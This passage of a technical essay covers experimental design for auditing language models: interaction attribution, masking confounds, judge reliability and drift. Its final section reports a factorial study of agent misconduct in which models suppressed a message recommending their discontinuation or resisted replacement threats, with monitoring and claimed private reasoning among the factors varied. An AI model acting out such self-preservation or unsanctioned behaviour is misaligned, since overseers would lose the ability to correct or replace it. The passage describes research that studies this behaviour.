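An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024), uses the coefficients of the 0/1 coding, known as the Möbius transform. Each coefficient counts only when all its parts are present, so deleting a group of parts removes every coefficient that involves at least one of them. This is the "at least one" rule of group testing. The method uses it to identify the coefficient in a bin, by repeating the runs with various groups deleted and recording whether the bin's total disappears. For K large coefficients, each involving at most t of the n parts, the number of queries grows in proportion to K × t × log n.

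One of their examples is the review "Her acting never fails to impress", simplified to its four largest coefficients. They sort the coefficients into four bins in two ways. In the first, two coefficients each have their own bin and the other two share one. In the second, one of the two that shared a bin has its own, so they can subtract it from the first sorting's shared bin to get the other. The sorting takes eight runs, but identifying the words by deleting each of the six in turn brings the total to 56. Testing every combination would take 64, so the method saves few runs on a six-word sentence. The reduction is much larger in simulations with up to 1,000 inputs.

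Kang and colleagues report in the SPEX paper that this method fails in practice because it amplifies noise. In the 0/1 coding, the auditor finds the coefficient for five parts by adding and subtracting 32 responses. If each response has an independent error of size σ, the coefficient's error is √32 × σ, or about 5.7σ. In the ±1 coding, every coefficient is an average, so its error shrinks as the auditor adds runs. The 2024 paper includes a version that tolerates noise, but its guarantee assumes the noise is small compared with the coefficients.

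### Random masks and boosted trees

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, gave up the structured masks. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw random masks, as ContextCite does, and record the response to each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. A decision tree predicts the response by asking whether one part is present, then another, and so on. Boosting adds up many trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left.
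3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were usually enough.
4. Refit those coefficients to the original results if this improves predictions on held-out masks.

The third step is exact and needs no further queries. Suppose a tree first asks whether A is present. If not, it predicts 10%. If so, it asks about B and predicts 30% with B and 10% without. The split on B is 20 + 10x_B, the average of its two branches plus half their difference times x_B. Applying the same rule to the split on A gives

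(10 + 20 + 10x_B)/2 + x_A(20 + 10x_B − 10)/2 = 15 + 5x_A + 5x_B + 5x_A x_B.

The tree therefore contains two main effects and one interaction.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256–512 words, HotpotQA questions with 64–128 sentences, and MS-COCO, where the inputs were 60–85 image patches and caption words. They used small models, with DistilBERT for the reviews, Llama models for the questions, and CLIP, which matches images with text, for the captions. For n inputs, they used 2, 4, 6 or 8 times n log₂ n masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 masks for 100 inputs.

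ProxySPEX predicted the model's responses to new masks about 15–25% better than a LASSO fitted to main effects alone. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of masks grew, while the LASSO stopped improving. Removing the parts of the input selected by ProxySPEX also changed the model's output more than removing those selected by the LASSO.

On the reviews and captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the queries. Butler and colleagues estimate that SPEX needs roughly 20,000 queries for 100 inputs, so ProxySPEX would need about 2,000. That is still more than 60 times the 32 masks ContextCite used in its example with 98 sentences. An auditor who already has a large set of random masks can fit trees to the stored results without sending another query.

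### Why the random masks did better

SPEX performs badly on a small budget because too many effects share a bin. In its HotpotQA tests with 64–127 sentences, it found an average of 73 coefficients. If 73 large coefficients fall at random into 256 bins, about 75% will be alone in a bin. But for 100 inputs, even the largest budget in the ProxySPEX comparison, about 5,300 queries, allows only 32 bins per grouping, because 64 bins would take 7,872 queries. With 32 bins, only about 10% of the coefficients would be alone, which is too few for subtracting known effects to help much.

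The trees also have fewer combinations to search. SPEX treats every combination of up to five parts as a candidate, while a tree first looks for single parts that matter and then for parts that change the response in each branch. If ten of the 100 parts have main effects, those ten form only 45 pairs, compared with 4,950 among all 100. This advantage depends on effect heredity, the assumption that interactions usually accompany main effects.

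So random masks with a well-matched surrogate beat structured masks with a decoder that ignores heredity. This doesn't show that random masks are better than planned ones, because Butler and colleagues changed both the masks and the surrogate. They did not report results for trees fitted to SPEX's masks or to a balanced set such as a foldover. Either test would show how much of the improvement came from the trees.

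*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) also fits trees to random masks, and found that changing the sampling probabilities made little difference among the random schemes it tested. *PolySHAP* (2026), however, proves that when every mask is paired with its mirror image, KernelSHAP's additive regression gives exactly the same Shapley values as a regression with a term for every pair of inputs. Pairing the masks can therefore replace the more complex surrogate, but only for estimating Shapley values. The additive regression still doesn't show which inputs interact.

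Thies and colleagues improved on ProxySPEX with ProxySHAP, which extracts interactions faster and so makes deeper trees practical. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, and tuning the trees' settings reduced the errors further. Many of the datasets were tabular and used to study tree-based models, which favours a tree surrogate, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on language and image models.

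ProxySHAP can also estimate interactions in the trees' errors and add them to the result. This correction removes bias but adds noise, which grows quickly with the number of inputs and the size of the interactions. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. With n inputs above that range, the number of masks should be much larger than n^(k−1) for interactions of up to k inputs. For interactions of up to three passages among 100, that means far more than 10,000 masks, so most auditors should leave the correction out.

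The evidence for chatbots is still limited. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) rates SPEX as easy to transfer to other models because it needs only inputs and outputs, but notes that it has been tried on only a handful of datasets.

### Do large interactions come with their parts?

Butler and colleagues checked the heredity assumption on 20 samples from the review and caption tasks. They found the coefficients with SPEX, which doesn't assume heredity, so the check wasn't circular. For each combination with one of the largest coefficients, they removed one part at a time and counted how often the smaller combination's coefficient was also among the largest. For a triple ABC, the smaller combinations are AB, AC and BC. The average rate was above 80% in both tasks.

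That figure overstates the evidence because it includes main effects. A main effect involves only one input, and removing that input leaves the constant term, which is nearly always large, so main effects score close to 100%. If half of the largest coefficients were main effects, the average would reach 80% even if interactions scored only 60%.

A second, more convincing measure is whether each combination can be built up one part at a time, with the coefficient at every step among the largest. For a pair, this means at least one of its parts has a large main effect, which is the weak form of heredity. Nearly all the largest coefficients met this condition. A stricter measure, which requires every smaller combination of the same parts to have a large coefficient, gave lower scores, and these fell as the researchers included more coefficients. The data therefore support weak heredity better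 than strong heredity, at least for DistilBERT and CLIP, neither of which is a chatbot.

Some of this hierarchy arises because a main effect is an average over the other inputs. In the tree above, the rate rises by 20 points only when A and B are both present. Random masks include each part in half the runs, so A and B each have a main effect of 10 points. A trigger that needs two parts is therefore usually visible in the main effects.

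A screen can still miss such a trigger if the two parts rarely appear together. When each prompt contains three of 15 parts, only one in seven of the runs that contain A also contain B, so A's apparent effect falls to 2.9 points. A screen that tests each part alone in an otherwise empty prompt detects no effect. Triggers with more parts are also harder to find. If the trigger has five parts, each has a main effect of only 20/16 = 1.25 points under ordinary random masking, and an auditor could easily discard all five as unimportant.

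The worst case for trees is a pair of parts that interact but have no main effects. Suppose A is an instruction to reply in French, B is a user message in French, and English is used for each when the part is absent. If the model gives a confused reply 25% of the time when the languages differ and 5% of the time when they match, both main effects are zero and the interaction is −20 points. This can happen only when the rate of confused replies is the same with both parts as with neither. If confused replies occurred only when both parts were present, the main effects would reveal the pair.

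A tree has no good first split in this case, because splitting on A helps only if the tree then splits on B. Before either split, A looks no better than any irrelevant part. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves a lower bound on the resulting error for trees that choose each split by its immediate benefit. With d inputs and at most 2^(δ(d−1)/2 − 2) samples, the expected error is at least a fraction 1 − δ of the variation in the response. For 100 inputs and δ = 1/2, that is at least half the variation, even with about 7 million samples. Butler and colleagues found in a simulation that their trees also did poorly when the response consisted of ten random five-part interactions with no smaller effects.

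Weak heredity is enough to avoid this. In the sycophancy study by Ping and colleagues, the effect of invented sources reversed depending on the timing of the false claim, but timing also had a large main effect. A tree would probably split on timing first and then find opposite effects of the sources in the two branches.

An auditor can check for pure pairs without more queries. For each pair, they multiply the two parts' columns of signs and correlate the product with the stored responses. With 1,000 random masks and 100 parts, fewer than one of the 4,950 pairs should exceed a correlation of 0.12 in either direction by chance. A pair that explains 5% of the variation has a correlation of about 0.22, so it should stand out. For triples, a cut-off of about 0.15 is enough. Calculating the correlations for all 161,700 triples takes little time, although estimating that many coefficients together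 would be impossible with 1,000 runs.

### Interactions and prompt sensitivity

Small changes to a prompt's format can change a model's answer. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (ICML, 2026), Qin, Wang and colleagues tried to explain this through interactions between words. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. The factors were the words of the question and its options, and the response was the log-odds of the correct answer.

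The study used exhaustive masking instead of a sparse search. One example, a 13-word question about which of four animals does not lay eggs, has 2¹³ = 8,192 masks. The researchers used these to calculate AND interactions, which are the Möbius coefficients, and OR interactions, which take effect when at least one word in a set is present. They compared the largest interactions across formats.

In that question, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. Across the models, when the format changed the answer, about half of the large interactions reversed direction and only 3–7% stayed similar in size and direction. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the large interactions reversed direction or changed in size by more than a factor of two.

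Qin and colleagues summarise this instability in a score. For each large interaction, they divide the change between two formats by the average of its absolute sizes in those formats, then average the results across interactions. The score ranges from 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal. The models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. An interaction that keeps its direction has to grow or shrink by a factor of about 4.5 to score 1.27, so even the most stable model's interactions varied a lot.

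Scores were lower for larger models, for models trained to follow instructions, and for models that use all their parameters on every token rather than a subset. Adding worked examples to the prompt also lowered scores, and the first example usually had the largest effect. Interactions among a few words were the most stable. All four factors made these interactions even more stable but had much less effect on interactions among many words.

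The contrast between interactions of few words and of many may be partly an artefact of the coding. A Möbius coefficient for nine words adds and subtracts 512 responses. If a new format shifts each response slightly and independently, the coefficient shifts by about √512 ≈ 23 times as much, compared with 2 times for a pair. Kang and colleagues preferred Fourier coefficients because of this amplification of noise. Selecting interactions whose coefficients are large in at least one format also exaggerates the changes between formats, because some are large in that format only by chance.

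Qin and colleagues treat the interactions as the patterns the model uses to reach its answer, partly because together they reproduce its response to every mask. But the full expansion does this for any function of 13 present-or-absent words, even one whose outputs are random numbers. Their better evidence is that the largest 3–5% of interactions reproduced the responses closely. This shows the response has a fairly compact description, but not that the model computes it that way. For an auditor, the main lesson is to measure an important interaction again in another format before relying on it, even if both formats produce the same answer.

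## Which confounds can no choice of runs remove?

No choice of runs can remove a confound within a single factor, which occurs when switching the factor changes more than the auditor meant to change. Even a full factorial design can't remove it, because every run without the factor contains the same unwanted changes. The other kind of confound, aliasing, comes from the choice of runs, so a better choice can remove it.

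### What else a deletion changes

Suppose an auditor deletes one 300-word passage from a context of ten passages. The prompt gets 300 words shorter, the later passages move closer to the start, and a phrase such as "the second trial confirmed this" may no longer refer to anything. The measured effect of the passage includes the effects of these changes.

If removing any passage lowers the rate of a behaviour by 1 point simply because the text is shorter, every passage's estimated effect will be 1 point too high. The ranking of the passages will still be correct, but an irrelevant passage will appear to matter. A design with the same number of passages in every run avoids this error only by measuring the passages' effects relative to one another instead of their absolute effects.

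Careless deletions can also leave stray blank lines or quotation marks. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added such characters to the beginning and end of multiple-choice prompts. The most harmful of several variants lowered accuracy by 5 to 22 percentage points for six open models, averaged over six benchmarks, and by less than 2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These figures therefore overstate the typical loss.

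A placeholder such as "[passage removed]" holds the place of the removed text, but it also shows the model that something is missing. Models often fail to notice this without a placeholder. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify what is missing from a text, and they did worse when less was missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that placeholders at the gaps recovered much of the lost performance. A model that sees a placeholder may therefore become more cautious or ask for the missing text, which it would not have done after a silent deletion. The same problem arises with tools, because an empty search result also gives the model information it can act on.

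### Missingness bias

A prompt with half its sentences missing is unlike almost anything a model normally receives, and the answer may change for that reason alone. Researchers call the resulting distortion missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by how much masking changes the frequency of each answer:

bias = Σ q_c ln(q_c / p_c).

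Here p_c is the share of complete inputs for which the model gives answer c, and q_c is the share after masking. The bias is zero if the shares stay the same. In one example, an image classifier correctly detects a brain tumour, then switches to "healthy" when black squares cover other parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible.

Sridhar and colleagues' correction, MCal, adjusts the model's output scores without changing the model. It fits a linear transformation that brings the answers to masked inputs as close as possible to the answers to complete ones. MCal works better with a separate transformation for each masking rate, because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing. The researchers report that MCal often matched or outperformed retraining the model on masked inputs.

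They tested text using Llama 3.1 8B and two sets of medical exam questions, replacing up to 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". Text seems harder to correct than images or tables. Retraining left a bias of 0.170 and 0.152 on the two question sets, compared with at most 0.027 on images and 0.007 on tables. If a model spread its answers evenly over four options, a bias of 0.17 would mean that one option had risen from 25% to about 52%.

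These results don't show that the correction gives better explanations of text, because the main test of explanations used brain scans. The measure also counts every shift in the answers as bias. A model should change its answer when masking removes the symptoms from a medical question, so a correction that pulls the answer back towards the original could hide a real effect.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) provides stronger evidence on text, using current models. The study deleted every noun from tests that ask whether one sentence follows from another. After the deletion, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 87% of the items on one benchmark the same answer, up from 52%. Muse Glimmer 30B gave at least 96% of the items the same answer on each of three benchmarks.

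Recentring corrects for the drift towards one answer by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro appeared to keep only 22% of its above-chance accuracy on that benchmark without the correction, but 49% with it, so roughly a third of the apparent loss came from the drift. The drift should be smaller in a typical audit, because deleting a few passages damages a text less than deleting all its nouns.

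The drift toward a model's default answer can reverse an auditor's conclusions. If the auditor is studying that default answer, deleting almost any passage makes the answer more likely, so almost every passage seems to count against it.

Recentring and MCal both need output scores, such as log-probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities. (An endpoint is one provider's version of one model.) An auditor without log-probabilities can at least count how often each answer appears at each masking rate.

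Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also show that deleting words does not always delete the information. In the older benchmarks, words such as "not" often reveal the answer, and they remain after the nouns are deleted. On 368 newly written items, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy without nouns when the items had such cues. Getting the same answer after a deletion therefore doesn't prove that the deleted text was irrelevant.

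### Replacements and controls

Four remedies are available, and an auditor can combine them:

| Remedy | What it controls | Cost | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the part with neutral text of equal length | Length, position, gaps | Writing and checking a replacement for each part | The replacement has content of its own |
| Use several wordings per level | Accidents of one wording | More writing, but no more queries | The wordings may differ in meaning |
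| Shuffle the order of the parts | Position | The result no longer describes the original order | Some texts make no sense when shuffled |
| Remove irrelevant parts as controls | The effect of deletion itself | One factor per control | The control may not resemble the part under study |

For the health assistant, the auditor could replace "I'm a doctor and I have a question" with "I'm at home and I have a question". Someone who doesn't know what the auditor hopes to find should write the neutral version before anyone sees the results.

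*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to fill the masked positions with fluent text, leaving the other words unchanged. Free paraphrasing, which an earlier method used, changes vocabulary, syntax and tone together, so nobody can tell which change mattered. The researchers explained 150 predictions by small BERT classifiers and compared the highest-scoring words with those that people had marked as important. On film reviews, their method reached an AUROC of 0.681, against 0.439 for free paraphrasing and about 0.51 for random deletion.

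This comparison is weak evidence about replacement text in an audit. People may mark different words from the ones the classifier relied on. On a grammar task, random deletion scored about 0.25, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with how the test handles its scores. The method also requires replacements that either preserve the classifier's label or push it towards another, so an auditor who used it would partly be measuring the instructions given to the writer.

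The easiest improvement is to use several wordings for each level. Suppose the effect of a claim varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one wording for "present" and one for "absent", the estimated effect has an error of about √2 × 3 = 4.2 points, however many queries the auditor sends. Spreading the same queries over five wordings of each reduces the error to about 1.9 points.

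A spare column of the design can often hold a control, such as an irrelevant passage of similar length. With six real parts, the eight-run design has its seventh column free. If the control passage appears to raise the rate by 2 points and a suspect passage raises it by 9, the content of the suspect passage accounts for about 7. Subtracting one control doubles the variance of the estimate, but subtracting the average of four controls increases the variance by only a quarter. Yuan and colleagues used the same idea when they masked random lines of a PDF to check that masking alone changed few answers.

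An auditor can also test the whole procedure on text with no meaningful pattern. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two BERT models on random strings of words or punctuation with random labels, then applied six attribution methods. The top scores should have been spread evenly over the positions. Instead, some methods consistently gave higher scores to certain positions or tokens, and this bias varied between models. The models were small classifiers, but the same check works on a chatbot. If an auditor shuffles irrelevant passages and whichever comes first always scores highest, position is distorting the audit.

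### Scores that create or hide effects

The measured response can be confounded too. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (EMNLP 2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity of models to prompt wording comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers first by conventional rules and then with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared each answer with the correct one.

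On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the conventional rule, which picks the option with the highest probability. The standard deviation was 28 points under that rule and 0.5 points with the judge. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On the harder GPQA questions, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On mathematics problems, where the rules already recognised equivalent expressions, it was 0.96 with either method.

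The mathematics result suggests that good rules can be as stable as a judge. The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret because the conventional rule scores the model's probabilities, while the judge scores a written answer. Part of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model write.

Averages can also stay stable across templates while individual answers change. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 27% (48% on GPQA), whether the model was right depended on the template. An auditor who wants to explain a single answer still has to consider wording.

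In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) attribute prompt sensitivity to prompts that never state the task or the allowed answers. Given such a prompt, a model often assigns the allowed answers so little probability that choosing the most likely one is close to random. Clear instructions helped in many cases but not all. A mask that deletes the instructions creates the same kind of prompt. An auditor can check for this problem by recording the total probability of the allowed answers in every run.

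Romanou and colleagues asked models to answer with a letter and still found that the most harmful typing and spacing errors lowered scores by 6 to 9 points. Paraphrases written by GPT-4o lowered most models' scores by about 1 point or less, though GPT-5's fell by nearly 6. Auditors should therefore take more care to keep spelling and layout constant than to avoid small differences in phrasing.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) reply directly to Hua and colleagues in *JudgeSense*, pointing out that the judge may also be sensitive to wording. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two equivalent instructions, and repeated the same instruction to measure ordinary noise. When judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, rewording lowered agreement by 18 points more than repetition did. The extra drop was about 6 points for factual correctness, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3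 for choosing the more relevant passage. None of these tasks supplied a correct answer to compare with, so the results don't contradict those of Hua and colleagues.

Giving a model judge a reference answer doesn't always keep its scores consistent when the prompt is reworded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tried five wordings on five models and measured agreement by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Repeating the same prompt gave 0.89. Changing the wording gave 0.47 for scoring answers against a reference on a five-point scale, and 0.28 for scoring open-ended quality. People who followed the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. Averaging over all five wordings takes five times as much computation, but a selective version achieved 86% of the benefit with about twice the original computation.

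If the auditor uses one judge prompt throughout, an unstable judge doesn't necessarily create false effects. It does so when a factor changes the style of the replies and the judge reacts to the style. Suppose the instruction to be supportive makes the health assistant's replies warmer but leaves the true rate of giving in at 20%. The judge catches 90% of the real cases. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other replies when they are plain and 15% when they are warm. The measured rates are

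0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22% and 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%,

which gives a false effect of 8 points. More queries would only make it look more certain. The auditor can detect the error by having people label a random sample of replies from each level.

A judge can also hide an effect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* examined errors in clinical notes and found that judges tend to overlook omissions, because there is no text to point to. If a factor makes the assistant leave out a safety warning, the judge may report no change. With a checklist of what a good reply must contain, the judge can check whether each item is missing.

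### Models that change during the audit

A provider can update a hosted model without telling its users. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider had redirected one of the eight to a different model, a change recorded in its public log. At that rate, a two-week audit would have about a 9% chance of encountering a change. The sampled endpoints were inexpensive, so the rate may not apply to the leading companies' own services. A 2025 study, which tracked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months, found between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at six providers.

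An update distorts the results most when the auditor makes the runs in the order of the table. In the first eight-run example, the supportive instruction (C) appears only in runs 5 to 8. If an update after run 4 raises every rate by 10 points, the instruction's estimated effect will be 10 points too high.

Randomizing the run order turns such a shift into noise that isn't systematically tied to any one factor. Blocking works better because it divides the runs into balanced batches, like the two halves of a foldover. An auditor who needs two days can do runs 1, 4, 6 and 7 on the first day and runs 2, 3, 5 and 8 on the second. A difference between the days then affects only the estimate of the three-factor interaction.

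When each run needs 100 queries, the simplest approach is to send 100 rounds, each containing all eight runs once in random order. A model update partway through then affects every run about equally. This takes no extra queries, but if the update changes the effects, the result is an average over two models.

The auditor can watch for updates by adding a few fixed prompts to every round. Chauvin and colleagues recommend prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can change which one is more likely. Their test uses five such prompts, sampled three times each, and would cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint if run every hour. However, log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests even when the model hasn't changed, partly because of the other requests the provider processes at the same time.

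### Half the context or nearly all of it?

Random masking usually deletes half the parts, although the auditor often wants to explain the answer to the full prompt. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) includes a method, C-LIME, that changes only a few parts at a time. The prompts stay close to the original, which should reduce missingness bias, but each run says less. If each part is absent from a share r of n runs, the variance of its estimated effect is about σ²/(n r(1 − r)), where σ² is the noise variance of a run:

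| Parts deleted per run | Runs needed, relative to deleting half | Runs that delete both copies of a repeated fact |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 25% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 2.8 | 1% |
| 2 of 98 sentences | 12.5 | 0.02% |

With log-probabilities, designs that delete only a sentence or two may need fewer extra runs than the table suggests, because much of the noise comes from interactions, which vary less when most of the context stays in place. Their more serious limit, shown in the last column, is that they miss the effect of repeated information, as leave-one-out does, unless the auditor guesses which sentences say the same thing and deletes them together.

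There seems to be no direct comparison of the two approaches on the same prompts. ContextCite's scores come from masks that remove about half the context, yet its top sentences still produced large drops when Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted them from the full context. Such masks can therefore identify the right sentences even if the estimated effect sizes are wrong.

For a question about one particular input, deleting 10–20% of the parts is probably better when log-probabilities are available. If the auditor has to count behaviours instead, masks that remove half the parts can produce a shortlist of suspects to test in the full prompt with new queries. With five suspects, the full prompt, five single deletions and ten double deletions take 16 runs. Deleting half the parts makes more sense when the parts are sometimes absent in real use, as optional instructions and user claims are.

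## What does a factorial audit of AI agents look like?

An agent's behaviour can depend on its instructions, its tools, what it reads during a task and whether anyone is watching. In a study published in April 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute varied 12 such factors at once and collected 628,653 samples across 23 models and 11 environments. They measured misconduct, which they call unsanctioned behaviour, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI.

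The study measures how the factors change the rate of such behaviour, because the rate alone is hard to interpret. A model that resists shutdown in a staged scenario may have a general tendency towards self-preservation, or the scenario may be so contrived that it could have led the model to do almost anything. Varying the threat separately from everything else helps to distinguish these explanations.

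### Twelve factors

The researchers call six of the factors strategic, because they affect whether misconduct would serve an agent that was pursuing a goal.

| Factor | Levels | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic** | | |
| Stated goal in the system prompt | 2 | present in 89% |
| Conflict between the AI's goal and people's goals | 2 | present in 75% |
| Threat to an AI | 3 | replacement 50%, other threat 25%, none 25% |
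| Human review of the AI's actions | 2 | implied in 25% |
| Whether the misconduct would work | 2 | would work in 85% |
| Claimed privacy of the model's reasoning | 8 | 5–25% each |
| **Non-strategic** | | |
| Instruction about misaligned behaviour | 5 | three kinds of warning, 5% each |
| Instruction about acting independently | 5 | 5–40% each |
| Instruction about how to reason | 6 | 5–30% each |
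| Irrelevant material in the environment | 2 | plentiful in 80% |
| Date of the scenario | 8 | equal |
| Name of the tag around the reasoning | 8 | equal |

For each sample, the researchers drew each factor's level independently. This is random masking with more than two levels and unequal probabilities. GPT-5 then judged whether the behaviour had occurred, using a description written for that environment.

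### Reading an odds ratio

The study reports effects as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of a behaviour at one level of a factor divided by the odds at another, where a behaviour with rate p has odds p/(1 − p). Increases from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by 5.2 and the second by 1.2. In the study's examples, changes from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds.

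They estimated the ratios by logistic regression:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here p is the rate of unsanctioned behaviour, b is a baseline for each model in each environment, and c₁(F₁) is the contribution of the first factor at its current level. If the contributions of two levels of a factor differ by 0.69, the odds ratio between them is e^0.69, or about 2. Because the contributions add, the odds ratios multiply. Two factors that each double the odds would raise a rate from 1% to about 4%, or from 33% to about 66%.

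The regression is Bayesian, and each contribution has a prior distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The prior keeps the estimates finite even when a level produces no cases, but with little data the estimates mostly reflect the prior. The researchers therefore left six models out of one comparison.

### Which factors mattered

The four factors with the largest effects were a stated goal, a conflict over goals, the instruction about misaligned behaviour and the instruction about independence. When a stated goal or a conflict had a clear effect on a model in an environment, it raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Threats to the AI and claims about private reasoning had less consistent effects, and the effects of human review were even less consistent.

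Whether the misconduct would work had little effect on how often models misbehaved. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that achieving something is not a strong motive for the misconduct. But this factor was often conveyed by a small detail, such as a calendar entry showing that two people would meet later that day anyway, while the conflicts often took several paragraphs to describe, so some models may have missed it.

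Irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, had almost no effect on Google's and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. An average over all 23 models would have hidden these differences.

More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, but much of that trend came from a single environment. In that environment, a manager asks the model to email a colleague opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the study counts failure to send the email as unsanctioned. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the manager to confirm first, which may be sensible. When the researchers removed this and three other ambiguous environments, the effects of goals and conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

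To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers fitted the regression with neither group, with each group alone and with both, then used Shapley values to divide the improvement in fit between the groups. The strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the improvement, and for most models their share was between 30% and 70%.

That figure depends on the mix of prompts. A two-level factor explains variation roughly in proportion to q(1 − q), where q is the share of samples at one level. A stated goal was present in 89% of the samples, so q(1 − q) was 0.098, compared with 0.25 for an even split. The stated goal therefore explained only about 39% as much variation as it would have in a balanced design. A different choice of six non-strategic factors could also easily have changed the result.

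### Circular analysis

The first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. A few environments took around a dozen attempts. This creates a risk of circular analysis, in which an auditor tunes a scenario until misconduct appears, removes one element, and attributes the subsequent drop in misconduct to that element.

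Suppose an auditor writes 20 versions of a scenario in which the model is threatened with replacement, and tests each version 20 times. The true rate of misconduct is 5% in all of them, and the threat has no effect. There is still a 79% chance that at least one version will produce three or more cases, an apparent rate of 15% or higher. The auditor keeps that version, removes the threat and measures a rate of about 5%. The drop is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one, but it makes the threat seem to have tripled the rate.

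New samples of the chosen version would expose that mistake, but not a subtler one. The versions may truly differ, in which case tuning selects one whose details, including the threat, happen to work well together. Almost any edit to that version could then lower the rate. An auditor can check for this by making an irrelevant edit of the same size and seeing whether the rate falls as far as it does when the threat is removed.

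Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against both problems by testing each revision on randomly drawn factor settings and randomly chosen models. They aimed for revisions that raised the average rate across settings, not only the rate in the most provocative one. They acknowledge that this protection is incomplete because they drew provocative settings more often. The tuning may have worked less well for the settings they drew less often, which would make those look safer than they are. The environments are also artificial, so the effects may not carry over to ordinary use.

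### What a balanced design could have saved

The factors allow 7,372,800 combinations, but a regression with only main effects, fitted to one model in one environment, needs only 42 coefficients, including the intercept. The study averaged about 2,485 samples per model-environment pair. At that size, chance correlations between the 41 columns raise the variance by only about 2%, according to the earlier least-squares formula, n/(n − p − 2). A design without those correlations would have reached the same precision with about 43 fewer samples per pair.

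Perfect balance, with every combination of levels of any two factors appearing equally often, would also have been impractical because the number of runs would have to be a multiple of 14,400. With only two levels per factor, 32 runs would be enough for a resolution IV design, and 256 would separate all 66 two-factor interactions. The average budget would have been enough to do each of those 256 runs nine or ten times.

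The unequal sampling reduced precision more than the randomness did. If a stated goal has a modest effect, measuring it with an 89/11 split takes about 2.6 times as many samples as with an even split. The researchers chose unequal shares to get more cases of rare behaviour. For example, if a goal conflict doubles the rate of a rare behaviour, including the conflict in 75% of the samples instead of 50% produces about 17% more cases, which helps to measure all the other factors. But it also raises the variance of the conflict's own estimated effect by about 56%, because few cases come from samples without a conflict.

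No design could have solved the problem of rare behaviour. In 74 of the 253 pairs of model and environment, a total of about 66,000 samples produced no cases. GPT-5 had none in 10 of the 11 environments. These samples show that the rate is low, but not what would change it. The researchers varied the number of samples per pair between 122 and 9,844 to get the most information from their budget, which probably saved more than a balanced fraction would have.

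A balanced design also can't help when a factor doesn't fit an environment. If the scenario is about a message recommending that the AI be discontinued, the auditor can't easily remove the threat to the AI. The 11 environments came from six basic scenarios, and seven of the 72 combinations of factor and scenario were missing. Järviniemi and colleagues say that fitting all 12 factors into each environment was the main obstacle to building more varied ones.

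### What the main effects leave out

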